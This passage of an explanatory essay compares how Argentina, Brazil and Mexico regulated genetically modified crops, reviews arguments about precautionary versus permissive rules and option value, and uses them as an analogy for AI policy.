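# Genetically Modified Crops in Argentina, Brazil and Mexico, and What Their Rules Suggest About Precaution Toward AI

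## The crops, the fears and three different outcomes

A genetically modified (GM) crop is a plant into which scientists have inserted genes in the laboratory. Farmers began planting GM crops on a large scale in 1996. By 2025 the crops covered a record 216 million hectares worldwide, according to AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data*. Soybean takes up half the area and maize a third, and cotton and canola make up nearly all the rest, according to the 2024 figures in Plantae's *Global Differences in Regulation of Genetically Modified Crops*.

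Argentina, Brazil and Mexico faced genetically modified (GM) crops in the same decade, with the same incomplete science, and ended up with very different rules. Argentina approved a GM soybean in 1996 and has kept approving GM crops, taking into account what its export customers accept. In Brazil a court halted GM soybeans, farmers planted them anyway, and in 2005 Congress passed a permissive law. Mexico has never allowed commercial planting of GM maize, and in March 2025 it wrote the prohibition into its constitution. Officials deciding how cautious to be with artificial intelligence (AI) face a broadly similar choice, and can see from these countries how such choices turned out over thirty years.

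### How a GM crop works

Conventional breeders cross plants that can mate with each other, and each cross reshuffles tens of thousands of genes. Genetic engineers move one gene or a few, and the gene can come from any organism, including a bacterium. They first build a construct, which joins the gene for the trait they want to a stretch of DNA that switches it on inside plant cells. One way to get the construct into a cell uses *Agrobacterium*, a soil bacterium that naturally inserts some of its own DNA into plants. Engineers replace that DNA with their construct. A cruder method is to shoot plant tissue with microscopic metal particles coated with the DNA. Either way, only a few cells take up the construct, and with the methods of the 1990s engineers could not choose where in the genome it landed. They kill the cells that lack it, grow whole plants from the survivors, discard most of those,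 and cross the best into varieties that farmers already like.

Each separate insertion is called an event, and the event is the unit that regulators approve. Argentine law defines an event as the insertion of one defined construct into the genome, and counts several copies in a row as a single event (Yankelevich, 2025, *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual*, a report for the US Department of Agriculture (USDA)). Position matters because the same gene can work strongly in one place and weakly in another, and because a construct can land in the middle of one of the plant's own genes and break it. A regulator who has examined one event therefore still has to examine the next. Breeders can also cross plants that carry different events to produce a stacked crop. One maize that Argentina approved in late 2024 or 2025 combines four events.

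Nearly all the GM crops in farmers' fields have one or both of two traits. One is herbicide tolerance, which lets a crop survive a weedkiller, usually glyphosate, sprayed over the whole field. Glyphosate kills plants by blocking an enzyme they need to make certain amino acids, and the tolerant soybean introduced in 1996 carries a bacterial version of the enzyme that glyphosate cannot block. Growers of other soybeans must find chemicals that kill weeds but spare the crop, spray each at the right stage, and plough or hoe out the weeds that survive. Growers of the tolerant soybean spray one product when the weeds come up and often don't need to plough. In Argentina, Yankelevich notes, the new seed also made it easier to sow soybeans straight after wheat, so many fields that had produced one crop a year produced two.

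A Bt crop makes its own insecticide, a protein from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* that binds to the gut wall of particular insects and punches holes in it. Farmers had sprayed the bacterium on crops for decades, but a spray washes off and cannot reach a caterpillar that has already bored into a stalk. A Bt plant has the protein in its tissues all season. The protein affects only certain pests. Before 2003, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Recent Trends in GE Adoption*, American Bt maize worked only against the European corn borer. In Argentina the trait matters most for maize that farmers sow late, when stem borers, armyworms and bollworms are at their worst. Many farmers now buy "stacked" seed, which has both traits, and in 2025 American growers planted it on 84 percent of their maize acres.

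Both traits help farmers but give shoppers no benefit they can see or taste, which partly explains why many shoppers were reluctant to accept even a small risk of harm.

### What nobody knew in 1996

The most personal worry was whether the crops were safe to eat. An inserted gene makes the plant produce a protein it did not produce before, and proteins are what cause food allergies. In March 1996, Julie Nordlee and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on a soybean given a Brazil-nut gene to improve animal feed. Antibodies from eight of nine people with Brazil-nut allergy reacted to the soybean protein, and the developer dropped the product. Testing could therefore catch an allergen from a food already known to cause allergies. For a protein from a soil bacterium, there were no allergic patients to test, so scientists had to judge the risk indirectly, from the protein's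 likeness to known allergens and how fast stomach acid breaks it down. Toxicity was similarly hard to test. Scientists could compare the new plant's nutrients and known toxins with those of the old one and feed it to animals for some weeks or months, but they had no data on people who had eaten it for twenty years.

Gene flow, the spread of genes from one plant population to another by pollen or seed, worried ecologists more than toxicologists. The risk depends heavily on the crop and the place. Soybeans mostly fertilise themselves and have no wild relatives in South America. Wind carries maize pollen, and Mexico is the crop's centre of origin, where people domesticated it and where its traditional varieties and wild relatives still grow. Many Mexican farmers replant their own grain and trade seed with neighbours, so an inserted gene could spread through seed as easily as through pollen.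 If anyone planted GM maize nearby, the gene would probably spread to native varieties. Nobody knew how it would affect them after thirty seasons of replanting, and nobody had a way to remove it.

Another fear was that weeds and insects would evolve resistance. When farmers spray one chemical on millions of hectares every year, the rare weed that survives leaves more offspring than its neighbours, and the same is true of insects that survive eating Bt plants. In 1997, scientists at Monsanto, which developed both glyphosate and the tolerant soybean, argued in the journal *Weed Technology* that weeds were unlikely to evolve resistance to glyphosate. Australian researchers had already found ryegrass that survived it. The evidence for insects was even clearer, because diamondback moths in Hawaii had overcome Bt sprays by 1990. The open questions were how soon resistance would develop and whether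 farmers would do anything to slow it down.

The standard way to slow resistance in insects is to plant a refuge, a patch of ordinary plants beside the Bt crop where susceptible insects survive and mate with the few resistant ones. Argentina requires a plan for managing resistance before anyone sows a Bt crop commercially. But Yankelevich reports that only half of Bt maize growers kept refuges up to the 2021/22 season, and around 30 percent in the two most recent seasons, after a drought and a plague of leafhoppers. Inf'OGM, a French organisation that opposes much of this technology, reports in *Global GMO acreage remains stagnant* that Brazil's sugarcane borer shows strong resistance to the protein in the country's first Bt sugarcane.

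The fourth worry was that farmers would come to depend on seed companies. Companies patent their genetic modifications, and a farmer who used to keep part of the harvest for seed may have to buy new seed every year, sometimes from the firm that also sells the weedkiller. Plantae lists dependence on patented seed from multinational companies among the main objections in the Latin American countries that restricted GM crops, alongside monoculture and heavier use of farm chemicals. National law determines how much a farmer depends on the seed company. Argentine law lets farmers save and replant seed and does not enforce patents on GM seed, which the seed industry has been trying to change for years.

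Laboratory tests could settle much of the allergy question before any seed was sold. They could show much less about resistance, and almost nothing about the effects on native maize over decades, because that evidence comes from large-scale planting. A government that refused to allow planting avoided any harm it might cause, but also couldn't find out whether there would be any.

### Risk and uncertainty

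The American economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). Under risk, the decision-maker knows the possible outcomes and the odds of each. For example, an insurer can set a premium for hail cover because it has decades of hail records. Under uncertainty, the decision-maker may be able to name the outcomes but has no good basis for putting odds on them.

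An example with invented numbers shows why this matters to a regulator. Suppose releasing a crop brings a gain of $1 billion but also has a probability *p* of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is *p* × $100 billion, so release is worthwhile on average if *p* is below 1 percent. If good records put *p* at 0.1 percent, the expected damage is $100 million and the case for approval is clear. But if competent people put *p* anywhere from 0.01 percent to 10 percent, the expected damage is between $10 million and $10 billion, and the calculation could justify either approval or refusal.

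Some decision theorists deny that there is any deep difference. They argue that anyone who approves or refuses a crop acts as if *p* were on one side of 1 percent, so it is better to write down a best guess and improve it as evidence comes in. This is sound advice for a single person, but a ministry will receive different guesses from the seed company and the peasant federation, and it has no record of past cases that could show either is wrong.

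The fears of 1996 differed in how closely they resembled the calculable risk that Knight's hail insurer covers. An allergen from a known food was close to that kind of risk. Resistance was almost certain to develop eventually, though no one knew when. The fate of native maize was uncertain in Knight's full sense, meaning that no one could calculate the odds, and it worried Mexico far more than Argentina. Debates about precaution are about how a government should act under that kind of uncertainty.

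### Where the three countries stand in 2026

The most widely used area figures come from the consultancy AgbioInvestor. Seed World's *Adoption Record* (2025) cites its 2024 figures of 67.9 million hectares for Brazil and 23.8 million for Argentina, behind only the United States. Brazil reached 70 million in 2025. Inf'OGM uses the same database for Mexico, where the area fell from 240,000 hectares in 2018 to about 10,000 in 2024. The counts of approved events come from Yankelevich for Argentina and from Castro's companion USDA report, *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual* (2025), for Brazil.

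| | Argentina | Brazil | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM area, 2024 | 23.8 million ha | 67.9 million ha | About 0.01 million ha |
| Crops allowed | 91 events: 50 maize, 25 soybean, 9 cotton, 7 in alfalfa, potato, wheat and safflower | 134 events: 65 maize, 25 cotton, 24 soybean, 10 eucalyptus, 7 sugarcane, 2 wheat, 1 bean | Cotton only, with no new varieties since 2019 |
| Who decides | Agriculture secretariat, after reviews of environment, food safety and trade | CTNBio, a commission of 27 members | Agriculture and environment ministries for planting; health regulator Cofepris for food |
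| GM maize | 99 percent of the maize area | 96 percent of the maize area | No commercial planting; constitutional ban since March 2025; imports continue |

Argentina rewrote its rules in 2026. *Resolution 255/2026* (2026), a summary by the Inter-American Institute for Cooperation on Agriculture (IICA), describes a framework that still requires authorisation before release and environmental, food-safety and commercial assessments, and that lets the authorities revoke a permit. In Brazil, the technical commission's approvals are close to final. Castro writes that the National Biosafety Council, a body under the president's office, treats them as conclusive.

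Mexico's constitutional amendment bans growing GM maize outright, according to the translation in *Mexico Enacts Constitutional Amendment on the Protection of Native Corn* (Otero Arnaiz, 2025). Any other use needs an evaluation to show that it does not threaten biosafety, health or the country's "biocultural heritage", and what that means for imported grain remains unclear. *Día Nacional del Maíz* (Badillo, 2026) estimates that Mexico will use 48.2 million tonnes of maize in 2026 and grow 23.5 million of them. Most of its imports come from the United States, where GM maize dominates, so GM maize remains in Mexico's food chain. An earlier decree was meant to restrict such grain, but a trade panel ruled against it in December 2024 and the government revoked the relevant parts two months later (Beveridge & Diamond, *Mexico Bans the Cultivation of Genetically Modified Corn*).

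In October 2026 Mexico's Supreme Court took up a pending suit over GM maize at the request of an appeals court, according to SinEmbargo's *SCJN atrae juicio sobre maíz transgénico y semillas nativas* (2026). A day later, El Imparcial's *La Suprema Corte falló a favor del maíz mexicano* (2026) reported that the court had ruled to protect native varieties while the suit continues.

Mexican cotton shows that a government can end a GM crop without forbidding it. Opportimes' *GM cotton seeds in Mexico*, citing the USDA, reports that the only GM cotton seeds Mexico allows are obsolete and mostly unavailable on the world market. Low prices, costly inputs and drought are also shrinking Mexican cotton as a whole. Textile Insights' *Mexico's Cotton Sector Under Pressure* gives a forecast of just over 70,000 hectares for 2025/26, down 45 percent in a year.

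### Why the record interests people who think about AI

A few firms sell this technology. Six companies hold all thirteen events that Argentina approved in late 2024 and 2025, and three of them hold the nine for maize. Similarly few companies train frontier AI, today's most capable general-purpose models.

The evidence on GM crops is also still disputed after thirty years. Castro credits biotechnology with tripling Brazil's agricultural productivity, while Inf'OGM points to the native vegetation cleared as soybean fields expanded. Neither separates the effects of the inserted genes from those of other changes on Brazilian farms. The three governments had to take a position in the 1990s, when the oldest commercial fields were a season or two old and refusing a permit was as much a decision as granting one. Legislators considering an AI bill are in much the same position, despite the differences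 between seeds and AI models.

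## What precaution and permission mean

A precautionary rule restricts an activity that might cause serious harm, before anyone has proven that it does. A permissive rule allows the activity, usually after a limited review, unless someone shows evidence of harm. Most rules for GM crops mix the two. The "precautionary principle" itself has no agreed wording. *Safety, risk and the precautionary principle* (Conko, 2003) cites a survey that found at least 19 versions, some of which contradict others. Gregory Conko wrote for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American think tank that opposes most regulation, but supporters of precaution also complain that the principle is vague.

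The writer of a precautionary rule must decide which harm to prevent, how much evidence of that harm is enough, and what officials should then do. The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), treats these as the legs of a tripod, each of which the rule-maker can adjust. One of his examples bans any activity that might possibly lead to irreversible harm. Another addresses the same harm but requires people to replace an activity with a feasible alternative once there is some scientific evidence that it will lead to that harm. A seed company could operate under the replacement rule, but the ban would stop nearly every new crop, because nobody can show that irreversible harm is impossible.

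### Three official formulas

The most quoted statement of precaution is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. Under Principle 15, governments facing a threat of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment may not use a lack of "full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This rules out waiting for complete proof, but it sets no minimum standard of evidence and obliges nobody to act. A government that studied a GM crop, judged the danger too speculative and approved the crop would not have breached Principle 15.

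The Wingspread Statement goes much further. In January 1998, the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) and its partners brought together 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. The participants called for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, whether or not the threat is serious, and even if some causal links are "not fully established scientifically" (full text in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle*, 1998). They did not specify the measures, but they put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity and wanted decision-makers to consider every alternative, including no action. The statement has no legal force.

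The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety is legally binding and deals specifically with GM organisms. The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted it in Montreal in 2000. Brazil and Mexico later joined, while Argentina signed but did not ratify. The protocol covers living GM organisms that cross borders, including seed and whole grain but not the oil pressed from them. Article 10.6 applies to organisms meant for release into the environment, such as seed for planting, and Article 11.8 applies to grain for food, feed or processing. Under both, a government may take a decision on an import to avoid or minimise possible harm, even if it lacks scientific certainty about the extent of that harm.

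Article 1 of the Cartagena Protocol refers to Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, but Articles 10.6 and 11.8 leave out both of that principle's limits, that the harm be serious or irreversible and that the measure be cost-effective. A government may therefore refuse an import on grounds that Principle 15 would not cover. It may also approve the import, because the articles do not require it to refuse. Conko writes that the Protocol repeats Rio's wording, but these two articles do not repeat it in full.

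| | Harm that counts | Evidence | Remedy | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rio, Principle 15 | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Less than full certainty; no minimum | Cost-effective measures, with no clear duty to take them | Weak |
| Wingspread | Any threat to health or the environment | Some causal links may be unproven | Measures should follow; proponent bears the burden of proof | Strong |
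| Cartagena, Articles 10.6 and 11.8 | Possible adverse effects on biodiversity, taking health into account | Certainty about the extent of harm may be lacking | Any import decision, including a ban, but no duty to restrict | Weak, though it allows strict rules |

Weak precaution means that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction, while strong precaution means that uncertainty is a reason to act. Supporters of the strong version usually add that the company must show its product is safe. By these definitions the Cartagena Protocol is weak, but its other articles give a good deal of help to a government that wants to be strict. Before deciding on imported seed, the government must ensure that someone assesses the risk, and it can make the exporter do the assessment and pay for it. The government has 270 days to decide, and the exporter may not treat a missed deadline as consent.

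The negotiators also agreed, in Annex III of the Protocol, that assessors should not necessarily treat missing knowledge as a sign of a particular level of risk, of no risk or of acceptable risk. The importing government can change its decision when scientists learn more. An exporter with new information can ask for a review, and the government must answer within 90 days.

### Who has to prove what

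The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. A strong precautionary rule puts that burden on the company, so the crop stays off the market, while a permissive rule puts it on the objector, so farmers can plant the crop.

The company has to prove its crop safe up to some threshold, and the argument is over how high that threshold should be. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes as a misconception the assumption, common among critics, that the company must prove complete safety, which no one can do for any food. The burden of proof also gives the company a reason to run studies, because it cannot sell the crop until it has shown safety. If a product counts as safe until proven otherwise, its maker may prefer not to look for harm.

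Conko points out that by 2003 every country growing GM crops commercially already required producers to satisfy at least one regulator before selling, so he concludes that shifting the burden of proof cannot be what separates strong precaution from weak. His better complaint is that supporters of precaution could not say when they would have enough data to allow large-scale planting. American pesticide regulators use a fixed procedure. They find the highest dose that has no observable harmful effect on laboratory animals, then divide it by ten because people may differ from animals, by ten again because people differ from one another, and often by another ten to protect children. A chemical that meets the requirements can go on sale. The Wingspread formula does not set a point at which precaution ends, which is a fair objection to it.

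Regulators will make mistakes however high they set the threshold. A false alarm means restricting something harmless, and a missed harm means allowing something harmful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies submit 110 crops, of which 10 are harmful, and nobody knows which. A lenient reviewer rejects 8 of the harmful crops and 10 of the harmless ones. A strict reviewer rejects all 10 harmful crops and 40 harmless ones. The strict reviewer avoids two missed harms but raises 30 more false alarms, so the stricter review is better only if one missed harm is worse than 15 false alarms.

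Research scientists usually take more care to avoid false alarms than missed dangers, because a false finding misleads everyone who builds on it. Several philosophers discussed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy think regulators should do the opposite, since wrongly believing that a substance is safe can be disastrous. A regulator can reduce both mistakes at once only by getting better evidence.

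### Permission and substantial equivalence

In its purest form, permission involves no review. Wang, in *A comparative study on the governance approaches for biotechnological risks* (2025), describes the "proactionary principle", whose supporters consider new technology safe and beneficial until proven otherwise. They put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to hold it back and rely on repairing damage afterwards. Wang's main objection is that nobody can repair irreversible damage.

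No country that grows GM crops commercially went that far. Under a permissive GM rule, the company has to show fairly little before the burden of proof passes to the objector. In the 1990s the usual test was "substantial equivalence" to a conventional crop, an idea set out in 1993 by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries. Analysts compare the new crop with a conventional counterpart that people have long eaten, typically the same variety without the inserted gene. They measure protein, oil, fibre, vitamins and known toxins, and look more closely at any difference that falls outside the crop's natural range. They also test the new protein for toxicity and allergy risk. If the crops match and the new protein passes, reviewers treat the GM crop as equally safe. Anyone who still objects has to produce evidence of harm.

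Comparing a modified crop with its conventional counterpart is a sensible standard for food, because nobody ever proved ordinary soybeans safe either, but it reveals only the differences that analysts measure. In *Nature* in 1999, Erik Millstone, Eric Brunner and Sue Mayer called substantial equivalence a pseudo-scientific concept, partly because officials had never specified how different a crop must be to fail. They also noted that the developer had tested glyphosate-tolerant soybeans from unsprayed plants, although the crop was engineered to survive spraying with glyphosate. In 2003 the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the United Nations' food-standards body, described the comparison as the starting point of a safety assessment, not the assessment itself.

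Comparing nutrients doesn't show whether a GM crop will lead to resistant weeds or spread its pollen. The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity agreed in Annex III that assessors should consider a GM organism's risks alongside those of its unmodified parent "in the likely potential receiving environment". The same GM maize can therefore reasonably pass in a country with no wild relatives of maize and fail in Mexico, which has them. American and European officials also disagreed about whether to judge each product separately or screen everything made by genetic modification (Applegate 2001, *The Prometheus Principle*).

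### Sunstein's objection

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known case against strong precaution in *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002). He attacks the idea that governments must regulate whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He counts a risk as possible only if it is at least scientifically plausible. He accepts weak versions of precaution such as Rio's, which he thinks no reasonable person could reject.

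Cass Sunstein objects that a strong precautionary rule gives no guidance, because refusing to act also creates risks and the rule forbids those too. GM food is one of his examples. Some people fear that it will damage the environment and harm health. Others believe that refusing it will lead to many deaths, because GM crops could make food cheaper and healthier in poor countries. Both outcomes are possible, so a government that took the rule literally could neither approve the crops nor refuse them.

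He finds the problem in most regulation. Requiring long testing of new drugs protects patients from bad drugs but also delays good ones for patients who need them. If a government bans nuclear power, utilities may burn more coal. The expense of a rule can also harm people by making them poorer, because poorer people tend to be less healthy. The estimates he cites range from one death for every $7 million of regulatory cost to one for every $50 million. At $7 million per death, a rule that costs $200 million could lead to almost 30 deaths. He does not endorse any of these numbers, but his argument does not depend on them, because a plausible possibility of harm is enough to trigger the strong rule.

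People nevertheless feel that the principle tells them what to do, and *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) offers a psychological explanation. People mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain, tend to think of nature as benign, and worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. They therefore picture what could go wrong with a new crop and overlook what could go wrong without it. Conko's argument has a real example in 2002, when governments in southern Africa turned away food aid containing GM maize during a severe food shortage.

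Some of Sunstein's argument depends on an uncharitable reading. He quotes the Wingspread Statement as covering causal links that are "not established scientifically", but SEHN's text has "not fully established", and leaving out "fully" makes the statement look more extreme. The legal scholar Noah Sachs replies in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* that the strong principle shifts the burden of proof without demanding an end to all risk or ignoring trade-offs. Sachs is right that a company can meet a reasonable burden. But Sunstein could still ask why the government should not have to meet the same standard in showing that refusing the crop is safe.

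### Gardiner's and Steel's replies

Two philosophers tried to answer this objection by saying more exactly when precaution applies. Stephen Gardiner's *A core precautionary principle* (2006) starts from a decision rule called maximin, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a general rule, maximin is far too cautious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of one option that yields 7 or 6 and another that yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, because 6 is better than 5. If each option had a 99 percent chance of its better outcome, the first would be worth 6.99 on average and the second 14.9.

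Gardiner therefore recommends maximin only under four conditions, which he takes from the political philosopher John Rawls:

- The decision-makers have no reliable knowledge of the odds.
- They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options they would reject have outcomes they cannot accept.
- Those outcomes are realistic, so that a far-fetched catastrophe does not count.

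When all four hold, the paralysis disappears, because the cautious option has a worst case that people can live with. Gardiner's everyday example is buying insurance. Argentina's soybean in 1996 would have failed the condition that the gains matter little, since farmers and exporters cared a great deal about them. Defenders of native maize in Mexico could argue that all four conditions held there, although a farmer who wanted the new seed would be unlikely to agree about the gains.

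Steel thinks Gardiner avoids paralysis only by making the decision easy. Almost any sensible method of deciding will favour a precaution that has few drawbacks and reliably prevents a catastrophe, but Gardiner offers little help when the drawbacks are large. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes that Gardiner's rule fits even the clearest cases.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes two reasons for giving the worst case extra weight. One is dislike of unknown odds. The other, which the paper favors, is the belief that bad outcomes deserve more attention even when the odds are known. On that view, a government could remain cautious after scientists had worked out the odds, which Gardiner's conditions would not support.

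Steel proposes that any precaution be proportionate, which he defines by two requirements. Consistency means that the rule used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means choosing the least costly precaution that passes the consistency test. He rejects two simpler ways to keep a rule from contradicting itself. Some defenders of precaution would ignore threats below a minimum standard of evidence, but the contradiction returns whenever the precaution's own harms meet that standard. Others would consider only the danger that prompted the precaution, as when a surgeon gives antibiotics to prevent an infection and disregards the growth of resistant bacteria. Steel sees no justification for leaving out a plausible and significant harm.

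Under his test, a rule to avoid anything that might cause serious harm is inconsistent when applied to GM maize, as Sunstein would predict. It recommends a ban because the maize might damage native varieties, and it recommends against the ban because a ban might raise food prices for the poor. A rule that requires good evidence of serious harm can avoid this contradiction. If the evidence about native varieties meets that standard and the evidence about food prices does not, the rule recommends only restricting the maize. If both meet the standard, the government needs a stricter standard or a milder restriction. Efficiency may favour a milder restriction anyway, such as keeping GM maize away from regions where farmers grow native varieties.

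Steel's method answers the charge of incoherence and has the advantage of covering the harms of refusal. It does not settle which evidence is good enough, and the two sides will disagree about that. To limit discretion, it requires the rule-maker to first choose the harm to avoid, then use the lowest standard of evidence that gives a consistent answer.

### What waiting is worth

A government can wait instead of permanently approving or refusing. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published the idea in 1974, and Claude Henry published a similar one the same year.

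Suppose a product yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods and has a 10 percent chance of causing an irreversible loss of 150. If the government waits one period, it may or may not learn whether the product is harmful.

| Choice | Calculation | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Release now, with no way back | 10 + 10 − (0.1 × 150) | 5 |
| Wait one period and learn the truth | 0.9 × 10 | 9 |
| Wait one period and learn nothing | Refuse, because release would be worth 10 − 15 = −5 | 0 |
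| Release now, with recall possible and a first-period harm of 30 | 10 + (0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 30) | 16 |

Waiting and learning is worth 9 and releasing now is worth 5, although a simple comparison of costs and benefits would favour release because its value is positive. By waiting, the government gives up the first period's benefit of 10. In the one case in ten where the product is harmful, it avoids the loss of 150 but forgoes the second benefit of 10, which saves 140. A one-in-ten chance of saving 140 is worth 14, so waiting is better by 4. The second benefit from a safe product does not affect the comparison, because the government gets it either way. Kai Purnhagen and Justus Wesseler, in *Precaution and the Precautionary Principle* (2025), call this the "bad news principle", meaning that the case for delay depends only on how bad the bad outcome is.

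The example also helps when nobody knows the odds. If the chance of harm could be anywhere from 1 to 30 percent, releasing now is worth 18.5 at the low end and −25 at the high end, while waiting and learning is worth 9.9 and 7. A government that distrusts every estimate of the odds has good reason to prefer waiting, because its value varies less.

The case for waiting depends on learning. If the government learns nothing, it faces the same gamble a period later with half the benefit left, so it refuses the product and ends up with nothing. Releasing the product at the start would have been better. If a period of research has only some chance of revealing the truth, that chance must exceed 5 in 9, or about 56 percent, for waiting to beat release. A pause in AI development, like a moratorium on maize, is therefore worthwhile only if people learn from it.

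The case for early release is stronger when the government can reverse it. If the government can recall the product after one period, it can lose at most the harm done in that period. With a first-period harm of 30, release is worth 16, compared with 9 for waiting. The first-period harm would have to reach 100 before waiting did as well. But recall helps only if the government notices the harm in time. If the damage shows only after the second period, release is worth 5 again.

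Purnhagen and Wesseler apply this reasoning to GM crops and conclude that governments should release them at once. In their view, reports of irreversible costs remain speculative, while benefits such as lower pesticide use are real and irreversible, because nobody can take back a chemical already sprayed. They estimate how large irreversible costs would have to be to justify delay, and find that the costs of the crops they examined are far smaller. Their conclusion is strongest for crops that farmers have grown widely for decades, because many people have had the chance to notice damage. It is much weaker for GM maize in Mexico, where farmers have never planted the crop commercially and gene flow into native varieties might be impossible to undo.

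## Argentina: approval tied to what foreign buyers accept

Argentina had a procedure for GM crops before farmers there grew them for sale. Foreign seed companies wanted to run field trials during the northern winter, and in 1991 the agriculture secretariat created an advisory committee, CONABIA, to review their applications. The secretariat approved Monsanto's glyphosate-tolerant soybean in March 1996. Argentine farmers switched to it within a few seasons, and some of the seed was smuggled into Brazil. According to Yankelevich, all of Argentina's soybeans and cotton are now GM.

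Argentina's Congress has never passed a law on the safety of GM crops. Ministries regulate them through resolutions, which officials can rewrite without a vote. Resolution 763 set the general framework in 2011, and in March 2026 the economy ministry replaced it with Resolution 255/2026. The government wanted shorter reviews, lower costs and less paperwork, according to Seed World's *Argentina Revises GMO Regulations to Boost Innovation in Agriculture*.

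The government counts 134 GM products approved since 1996, 38 of them under the current administration, which took office in December 2023. Many of the recent ones are not crops. In its *Hitos de Gestión 2024*, the secretariat's biotechnology office, the Coordinación de Innovación y Biotecnología, listed 25 authorisations from December 2023 through 2024, six for plants and 19 for microorganisms.

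### One soybean, three reviews

A soybean that the secretariat approved in November 2026 is an example of how the system works. The Argentine arm of a Chinese company, Beijing Dabeinong Biotechnology, applied for the approval. The soybean survives the weedkillers glyphosate and glufosinate and resists certain caterpillars. It combines three events that Argentina had already authorised, according to Punto Biz's *Aprobaron una nueva variedad de soja transgénica en Argentina* (2026).

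A new event usually starts in confined field trials. The developer applies to CONABIA, stating what it wants to plant, where, and how it will keep pollen and seed from escaping. Yankelevich reports about 60 of these applications a year, each of which can cover hundreds of events and dozens of sites. Inspectors from the seed institute and the food-safety agency visit the plots. A developer can skip Argentine trials if it has data from a country with equivalent growing conditions.

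CONABIA and the biotechnology office then have 180 days to assess what would happen if farmers grew the crop commercially. If the crop combines events that the committee has already cleared, they focus on whether the inserted genes might affect one another. CONABIA found that the Dabeinong soybean posed no new or greater risk than other soybeans, according to El Litoral's *Autorizan una nueva soja transgénica resistente a insectos y herbicidas* (2026). The public can comment only on technical points in the committee's draft decision, and the Secretaría de Agricultura, Ganadería y Pesca (2025) described the comments it invited on a Syngenta maize as non-binding. Nobody commented on the Dabeinong soybean.

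The food-safety agency, SENASA, reviews the crop as food and animal feed. Its assessors judged this soybean to be as safe as its conventional counterpart and no less nutritious.

Few other countries have anything like the last review. Officials in the markets directorate get 45 days to find out whether the crop's main foreign buyers have approved the event, and what Argentina could lose if they haven't. For soybeans they look above all at China, and for wheat and maize at Brazil. In this case they saw no major commercial risk as long as sale waited for approval by the European Union (EU).

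Agriculture secretary Sergio Iraeta signed the approval, Resolution 239/2026, on 25 November. Its second article bars the company from selling the soybean until the EU has approved it. CONABIA and the biotechnology office must also accept the company's insect-resistance plan before any variety can go on the national seed register.

Yankelevich writes that the whole process took about eight months under the rules in force in 2025. IICA notes that the 2026 rules allow the reviews to run at the same time. An approval covers the entire country and never expires, whereas an EU authorisation lapses after ten years unless the company renews it. IICA lists revocation among the measures for non-compliance, but a company that obeys the rules has no fixed date on which it must defend its crop again, even if weeds or insects have changed.

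### Waiting for the customer

The markets review grew out of a practice that Argentines called the mirror policy. European governments stopped approving new GM crops from 1998 to 2004. Argentina sold a lot of maize and soymeal to Europe, so its officials decided to release new events only after their main customers had approved them. Argentina approved no new event between 2001 and 2004. It approved its second soybean event only in 2011, fifteen years after the first, although Monsanto's long quarrel with farmers over seed royalties also discouraged companies from launching soybeans there.

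An American case supports Argentina's caution. Syngenta began selling a Bt maize in the United States before China had approved it, and in late 2013 Chinese inspectors started rejecting American cargoes that contained it. Grain from thousands of farms is mixed in the same elevators, so farmers who had never bought the seed lost sales too. They sued, and Syngenta agreed to pay about $1.5 billion.

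Argentina now uses a milder version of the mirror policy. Once the three reviews are finished, the secretariat approves the event but forbids the company to sell seed until a named foreign buyer has accepted the event. The company can complete its Argentine paperwork while a foreign regulator is still deciding. It can also multiply seed under supervision while it waits, so thousands of hectares may be planted with a crop that nobody is yet allowed to sell.

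The mirror policy is better described as insurance for exporters than as precaution. Officials restrict the crop before any harm has occurred, as under a precautionary rule, but the harm they fear is lost sales. Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, the Wingspread Statement and the Cartagena Protocol all concern the environment or health. A crop could be safe and still fail the Argentine test because the European Union had not yet approved it. Officials also face little uncertainty in Frank Knight's sense, since they can look up whether China has approved an event.

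European and Chinese reviews give Argentina a useful second opinion on whether a genetically modified crop is safe to eat, as defenders of its policy could point out. The reviews are close to worthless for judging the effects of growing the crop, because regulators who approve a soybean for import mostly assess its safety as food and animal feed, not how growing it on millions of hectares affects weeds, soils and neighbours in Argentina.

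The policy does make clear what will end the restriction, a virtue Gregory Conko found missing from strong precaution. An applicant in Argentina knows exactly whose approval it needs, but it doesn't know how long that approval will take and has no vote in the country that grants it.

### Wheat that Brazil half accepted

Raquel Chan, a plant scientist at the National University of the Littoral and Argentina's research council CONICET, found the HB4 gene in sunflower and transferred it to soybeans, and later to wheat, to help them cope with drought. Bioceres, a company started in 2001 with money from about 300 farmers, took up the work. The wheat also tolerates the herbicide glufosinate. In October 2020, Argentina approved it, becoming the first country to approve a GM wheat for commercial growing.

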